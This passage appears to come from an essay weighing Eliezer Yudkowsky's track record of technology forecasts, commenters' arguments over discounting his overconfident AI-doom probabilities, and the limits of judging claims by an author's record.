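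In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive no later than 2010. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement, with little computing power, suddenly creating an AI that could rewrite itself and transform the world. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked out bad predictions and that a fuller review would look better for Yudkowsky. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something in the post.

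Most of these predictions were about when and how powerful technology would arrive, so they are only indirect evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement of how hard alignment is. The 2008 prediction is the most relevant, because if a weak system could turn into a superintelligence almost overnight, developers would have little chance to practise on anything in between. Progress so far has been more gradual, which weakens that part of the case for pessimism but doesn't refute his argument about the first critical try.

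One commenter strongly objected to Garfinkel's method. He said that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided big claims. The same kind of selection makes a company that discloses no incidents look safe. The commenter also said that hindsight makes Yudkowsky's early ideas seem more obvious than they were. Garfinkel replied that an unusually original thinker doesn't necessarily give unusually good probabilities.

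The commenter agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident but preferred to correct for it instead of ignoring him. In his example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of a few key claims and other researchers are 10% sure. Halving Yudkowsky's figure to 45%, then weighting it at 30% and the others' figure at 70%, gives about 20%, twice what the other researchers believe. A second commenter thought differences of this kind can matter far more than a factor of two. Preventing a pandemic that would cause extinction matters in only one future out of 10,000 if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, but in more than half of futures if the chance is below 50%.

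Near-certainty is also hard to justify under the 1 in *x* rule. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom gives survival a 0.01% chance, so the chance that they will ever raise that estimate to 1% can be at most 1 in 100. People who have already had to abandon several confident predictions should doubt that their current beliefs are so secure.

Optimists have made bad predictions too. Hanson praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by writing down facts and rules by hand, and Garfinkel considers Cyc a clear dead end. Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that they had expected too much of companies' precautions. An author's record matters most when we can't check a claim ourselves, as with a probability given without reasons or a company's account of its private tests. When someone gives reasons, we can ask whether we would accept them from a person we usually disagree with.
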